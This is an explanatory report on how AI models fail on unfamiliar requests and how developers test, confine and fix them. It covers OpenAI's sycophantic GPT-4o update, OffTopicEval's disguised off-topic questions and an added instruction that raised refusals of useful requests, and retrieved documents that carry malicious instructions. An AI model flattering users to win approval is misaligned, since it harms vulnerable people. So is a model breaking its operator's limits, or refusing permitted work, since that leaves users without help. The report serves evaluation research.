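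Petri's results do largely agree with those from real prompts on how models rank. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 11 models by how often they misbehaved on WildChat prompts, and 53 of the 55 pairs were in the same order as in published Petri results. This could mean that ordinary conversations reveal a model's tendency towards serious misbehaviour. They also suggest another explanation, that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect common faults such as invented facts and poor judgment about when to refuse. If so, the agreement is little evidence that either method measures rare, serious failures.

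### Staged release and the GPT-4o update

In a staged release, a developer gives a new version to a small group of users and expands access if the results are good. These users' requests are real and current, so they can include uses that don't appear in any older log. But the developer still has to measure the right things, which OpenAI failed to do with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update combined several changes meant to improve how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. One of them rewarded the model for replies like those users had given a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept *sycophancy*, or excessive eagerness to please, under control.

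OpenAI checked the update in several ways before release:

- Automated tests covered subjects such as maths, coding, chat performance and personality.
- Safety tests looked mostly at harm by malicious users, and also at high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health.
- Expert testers spent time talking to the model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks".
- A small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compared it with the old one through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

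The automated test results generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI was researching problems related to sycophancy, but none of the tests required for release tracked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' doubts and the users' approval, and it released the update.

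OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about mental health and emotional dependence. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

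The trial's measurements were a poor check because they relied on users' approval. The new reward had trained the model to win that approval, so the model would tend to score well. Unrepresentative inputs were probably not the main problem, since the trial users sent real requests.

People had also begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, according to OpenAI, which had seen much less of this a year earlier and had not made it a primary focus. Flattery can do great harm when someone is deciding whether to stop taking medication, though it may do little when someone asks for a recipe.

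OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and promised to give testers' judgments more weight and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In some cases it planned an "alpha" phase in which interested users would try a model before release and give direct feedback. These volunteers can describe problems that a thumbs-up button can't record, but they are unlikely to be typical users.

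### Failures that users don't report

Complaints are a poor measure of failure even when a developer hasn't trained a model to win approval. Potts and Sudhof had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, after leaving out explicit and adversarial ones. It found some kind of failure in 62,557 of them:

| Sign of trouble from the user | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| None ("invisible") | 79% |
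| Clear | 12% |
| Mixed | 9% |

In some invisible failures, the assistant confidently gave a wrong answer and the user accepted it. In others, the assistant gave a plausible answer to a question the user hadn't meant to ask, and neither side pointed this out. The most common pattern was an abrupt, unexplained end to the conversation.

The 79% figure partly reflects how short the conversations were. In 63% of all conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no opportunity to object to the reply. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. That is probably the fairer figure for people who had a chance to complain, and still high enough to make complaints unreliable.

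The labels are uncertain too. Opus made the final judgments from a short report, without reading the conversations. The report listed signals that three AI models had found earlier, such as a user's frustration or an assistant's refusal. Opus and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of these judgments, but on only 86% when they worked from the conversations instead. Some of the higher agreement may come from using the same report, so it doesn't prove that the labels are right.

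Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single-message prompts to four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original replies to under 10% for the newer models, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. The drop is good evidence of progress, but the finding that most failures remain invisible is much weaker evidence about current users, because no users were there to respond to the new answers.

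Complaint rates can also mislead developers about where a model fails most often. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often run the code and see that it doesn't work. Suppose a model fails on 10% of coding requests and 20% of medical questions, and users complain about half of the coding failures but only a tenth of the medical ones. The complaint rates would be 5% for coding and 2% for medicine, even though the model fails twice as often on medicine. To find the higher failure rate, the developer would have to check a random sample of medical answers, including those that users seemed happy with.

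## Limiting use and handling unfamiliar requests after release

Developers can't test every kind of request, so they also need a plan for the ones they missed. They can limit what the system is used for, so that it receives fewer unfamiliar requests, or keep its use broad and change how it handles them.

### Where a Waymo may drive

Companies that build self-driving cars state in advance the conditions in which a car may drive itself, such as places, types of road and weather. These conditions are the car's *operational design domain*. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, limits its domain partly by place and type of road. Until November 2026 it allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

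By Waymo's own figures, its cars had driven more than 270 million driverless miles by June 2026, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below human drivers' in Phoenix, but only 35% below in San Francisco.

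Waymo's driverless cars handled freeway construction zones poorly. After cars drove into some of these zones in May, Waymo paused freeway rides. In June, after at least 13 such entries, it recalled nearly 3,900 cars to fix their software, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred driverless Waymo cars from all its freeways on 11 November (Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026)). Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too but continued its city service.

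Even a narrow domain therefore has a long tail of rare conditions. The crash record gave little warning of this weakness. Waymo says the Burlingame entries involved no collisions, so they would not count as crashes. A condition that makes up a tiny share of driving also barely affects the overall rate in the failure-rate formula, however badly the cars handle it.

But the limits of a narrow domain can be changed. California was able to remove freeways from the domain without knowing why the cars had failed. The ban was much wider than the problem, since most freeway driving involves no closure. However, a rule against entering construction zones would have relied on the cars to recognise those zones, and their ability to do so was in doubt. Freeways are on the map, so the company can keep its cars off them even if the cars' perception is unreliable.

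### Can a language model be held to a topic?

A bank might want its assistant to discuss only banking. The usual method is a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's messages. But the model can still answer questions about chemistry. Such questions are out of distribution for the bank's intended use but ordinary for the model, so broad training makes the assistant harder to confine.

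Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested this method on 20 open-weight models and six closed ones. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including a bank helper and a scheduler of medical appointments, and gave each assistant three sets of questions:

- **On-topic questions.** ChatGPT-5 wrote 50 for each assistant, and three people checked them.
- **Plain off-topic questions.** These were 3,351 factual questions from MMLU.
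- **Disguised off-topic questions.** A Llama model reworded the MMLU questions to look like part of the assistant's job. For instance, a maths problem might become a question about appointment times.

If $A$ is the share of on-topic questions that the assistant accepts and $R$ is the average of its two refusal rates, its score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{2AR}{A+R}$$

This is the harmonic mean, which is low if either number is low. The table shows results in English.

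| Model | On-topic accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% | 79.9 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8 |
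| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60.1 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |

The best closed models stayed on topic fairly reliably, but most of the open models were easy to fool. The paper gives failure rates of 12.24% on plain off-topic questions and 70.72% on disguised ones. The first figure matches the average for Llama 3.3, Qwen-3 (235B) and Gemma-3 (27B), but in the paper's results those three failed on about 83% of the disguised questions. The 70.72 figure is the increase in their failure rate, in percentage points, from plain to disguised questions.

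Lei and colleagues also conclude that reasoning makes models more susceptible to off-topic requests, but their evidence is mixed. Across seven sizes of Qwen-3, reasoning lowered the average refusal rate on plain off-topic questions from 70% to 50% but raised it from 17% to 23% on disguised ones.

Answering one off-topic question made the model more likely to answer others. Llama 3.3, acting as a human-resources helper, normally refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions, but it refused only 53% of them immediately after answering a disguised one.

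The questions in this test are harmless, and few bank customers would bother to disguise a biology question. Lei and colleagues argue that an assistant that breaks its limits on harmless questions can't be trusted with more complex policies. That is plausible, but the test doesn't show it, because a model might ignore an instruction to avoid biology and still follow one against revealing account details.

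### Useful requests refused

Lei and colleagues tried to strengthen refusal by adding a line to the end of each user message. It told the model to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt. The effect on useful requests varied enormously:

| Model and language | On-topic accepted | Disguised off-topic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B), English | 99.6% → 98.3% | 4.2% → 85.4% |
| GPT-5, English | 99.1% → 98.2% | 63.4% → 73.4% |
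| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, English | 96.7% → 56.6% | 37.3% → 93.8% |
| Mistral (24B), Hindi | 66.6% → 18.6% | 94.7% → 99.7% |

Suppose 950 of every 1,000 requests are on topic and the other 50 are disguised off-topic requests. With Llama 3.3, the extra line would prevent about 41 off-topic answers and cause about 13 more refusals of useful requests. With Flash-Lite, it would prevent 28 off-topic answers and cause about 381 more refusals of useful requests. Flash-Lite's score fell only from 79.9 to 71.4 because the score weights both kinds of request equally, however common each is.

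A stricter assistant may wrongly refuse more questions in practice than in the test, because the test's on-topic questions were only those that all three checkers agreed were within the assistant's job. Real customers also ask borderline questions, such as whether a bank transfer will affect their taxes, and a stricter assistant would probably refuse more of those.

### Off-topic text and internal features

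A separate detector could check the topic instead. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* describes one that learns from on-topic text alone, without any retraining of the language model:

1. Sparse autoencoders identify the features that are active in each layer of Gemma 2, an open model. The detector averages them over the text, removes features that are common everywhere and keeps the ten strongest in each layer.
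2. It counts how often feature $i$ in one layer occurs with feature $j$ in the next, and turns the counts into probabilities:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij} + \alpha}{n_i + F\alpha}$$

3. It scores a new text by the average of $-\log q_{ij}$ over all its pairs. A high score means that the features follow each other in unusual ways.

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of on-topic texts with that pair, $n_i$ is the total for all pairs that start with feature $i$, and $F$ is the number of features, about 16,000. The constant α gives unseen pairs a small probability instead of zero.

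The table shows the share of *on-topic* texts that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of off-topic ones. The comparison method is a likelihood ratio between the original model and a copy fine-tuned on the topic. Each cell gives results for the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter models.

| On-topic and off-topic text | Feature transitions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts and film reviews | 62%, 34% | 0.7%, 1.7% |
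| One news topic and three others (average) | 36%, 47% | 73%, 75% |
| Voice commands of different kinds | 15%, 32% | 15%, 9% |
| 150 narrow kinds of request and everything else | 83%, 48% | 56%, 64% |

The likelihood ratio worked far better when the texts were very different, while feature transitions were better at separating news topics. Neither method would be acceptable for the 150 narrow kinds of request, where even the best result flagged nearly half of the legitimate requests. The paper attributes the transition method's failure there to its features being too coarse, so different requests activate many of the same ones.

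Some errors occurred because the categories overlap, and no detector can draw a sharp line there. When business news was the permitted topic, the technology articles that looked most like business were mainly about company finances, such as one on Intel's profits.

Limits are easier to enforce when software can check them exactly. Microsoft's five-turn limit on Bing chats needed only a counter, and a developer who doesn't want an assistant to send emails can withhold the email tool. Neither measure requires the model to recognise an unfamiliar request.

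### The parameter coverage ceiling

Wang and colleagues argue that some unfamiliar requests need help from outside the model, however well its developers train it. Let $L$ be the model's loss on a request, $\varepsilon$ the largest acceptable loss, and $\Theta$ the set of parameter settings that developers could reach in practice. The requests that the model could handle are then

$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon(\Theta) = \{x : \text{some } \theta' \in \Theta \text{ gives } \mathbb{E}[L(f_{\theta'}(x), y)] \leq \varepsilon\}$$

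They call the limit of this set the *parameter coverage ceiling* and place two kinds of request beyond it. Some need information that is missing from both the model and the data available for adapting it, such as yesterday's news or a private document. Others need more exact computation than any practical network can do.

Adding a search engine or a calculator extends the set to include whatever those tools can handle. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this result is true by construction.

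They also call their definition "deliberately loose" about which settings count as reachable, and the argument depends heavily on which ones do. The formula allows a different setting for each request, so if every possible setting counted, one would happen to output yesterday's closing share price, and that question would fall below the ceiling. It lies above the ceiling only because nobody could find the right setting without already knowing the price. The ceiling is therefore mostly a limit on information, and it moves whenever developers train on newer data. The claim about computation is less certain because it relies partly on experiments from 2023, which predate reasoning models.

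Still, the practical advice is sensible, because different gaps need different responses:

| What is missing | Possible response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A recent fact | Retrieve a document | Which team Messi plays for |
| An exact calculation | Use a tool | The product of two twenty-digit numbers |
| A method for several unfamiliar conditions at once | Split the problem into parts | A new drug in an unusual group of patients |
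| The user's intention | Ask a question | A maintenance form with no stated request |
| A fact that no available source contains | Abstain | A stranger's birthday |
| Authority or expert judgement | Pass it to a person | A disputed bank payment |

Asking the user a clarifying question would often help, though Wang and colleagues don't include it in their list. Vague requests caused much of the friction in the Stanford study of Claude conversations.

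Their ideal system diagnoses what is unfamiliar about a request, chooses a response, carries it out and checks the result. If the check fails, it tries again. They consider seven objections and accept one fully and another in part.

One objection is that outside help brings new failures, because a search can return the wrong document and errors can build up over several steps. They accept this in part, but reply that people can inspect a retrieved document more easily than a model's internal state. That helps only if somebody does inspect it. The document is also a new, untested input, and it may contain malicious instructions.

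They fully withdraw an earlier claim that their approach can achieve everything that changing the model can. Broad training happens before any request arrives, and choosing a tool later cannot replace it.

They argue that larger models will not solve the problem, because no model can know about events after its training. This argument is convincing for facts but less so for skills, where newer models have improved a lot. Another objection is that they have merely renamed existing techniques. They reply that what matters is the combination of diagnosis, choice, action and checking. But they admit that many existing systems lack at least one of these, so the evidence for the full combination is indirect.

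Their weakest reply is about speed. They say the slow process needs to run only when the system detects an unfamiliar request. But a question about Messi's team looks ordinary, so it might never trigger a search. An assistant would be safer looking up any fact likely to have changed, however familiar the question.

### When to abstain or call a person

Whether a model should abstain depends on how likely it is to be right and how much harm an error would do. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs $c$, and "I don't know" is worth 0. A model that is right with probability $p$ should answer only if

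$$p - c(1-p) > 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a wrong answer is penalized four times as much as a correct answer is rewarded, the model should answer only when it is at least 80% sure. If wrong answers aren't penalized, as on a test that only counts correct answers, it should always guess.

There is little direct evidence on whether assistants abstain at the right times. Wang and colleagues say that abstaining is often correct in high-stakes fields, but they don't measure how often models do it. OffTopicEval shows that some models refuse reliably when their instructions specify what to refuse. When a model lacks the knowledge to answer, it must instead detect that gap itself, which Claude 3.5 Haiku failed to do in the Karpathy example. The DRIFT probe predicted wrong answers fairly well from a model's activations, so a model may contain useful information about its own uncertainty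 and still answer.

A model could abstain whenever a detector flags a request, but this would also block good answers. The detector in the earlier worked example flagged 95 of every 1,000 requests, and the model would have failed on about 11 of them. Abstaining on all 95 would prevent about 11 errors and lose about 84 correct answers. By the formula above, that is worthwhile only if an error does nearly eight times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

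Passing those requests to people could save many of the 84 answers, but staff time is limited. If a service receives a million requests a day, passes on 1% of them and spends five minutes on each, it needs about 104 people working eight-hour shifts. Sataua notes that Waymo also has remote staff who can help when a car has problems. Those staff deal with one kind of work, whereas an assistant's reviewers might need to know medicine, tax law and COBOL.

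### Why fixes arrive late

Developers can also use unfamiliar requests to improve the model. They have to notice a problem, find similar cases, decide what the model should have done, train it on new examples and test the result. They can then keep those cases as permanent tests to catch the problem if it returns in a later version. A test set built this way represents past failures better than future requests.

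Each step takes time, and people's use of the model changes in the meantime. Suppose that every month 0.5% of requests shift to new kinds that the model handles badly, and that a fix takes four months. At any time, about 0.5% × 4 = 2% of requests are of kinds that haven't been fixed yet. If wider use doubles the monthly shift, the share rises to 4%. If each fix then generalises well enough to prevent half of the later problems, the share falls back to 2%.

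Rare failures also take longer to notice. If a service receives a million requests a day and one in ten million causes a particular failure, the failure happens about once every ten days. If users report one case in ten, the developer will wait 100 days on average for the first report, and may need several more reports to see a pattern.

Waymo's history shows that a fix can also be incomplete. The company updated its software after the incidents in May, but its cars entered another closure in November, a little over three months after freeway rides began to return. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California's regulator had found that the earlier measures did not stop the problem.

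Updates also make past evidence less reliable. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and cars keep changing, so the technology may now differ from what it was when many of the 270 million miles were driven. Similarly, a language model that has passed thousands of tests may behave differently after new training.

Retrieval can give a model new facts sooner, because a document added to a searchable collection can be available the same day. It helps much less with a missing skill or unsafe behavior, since fixing either usually requires new training and another round of tests.
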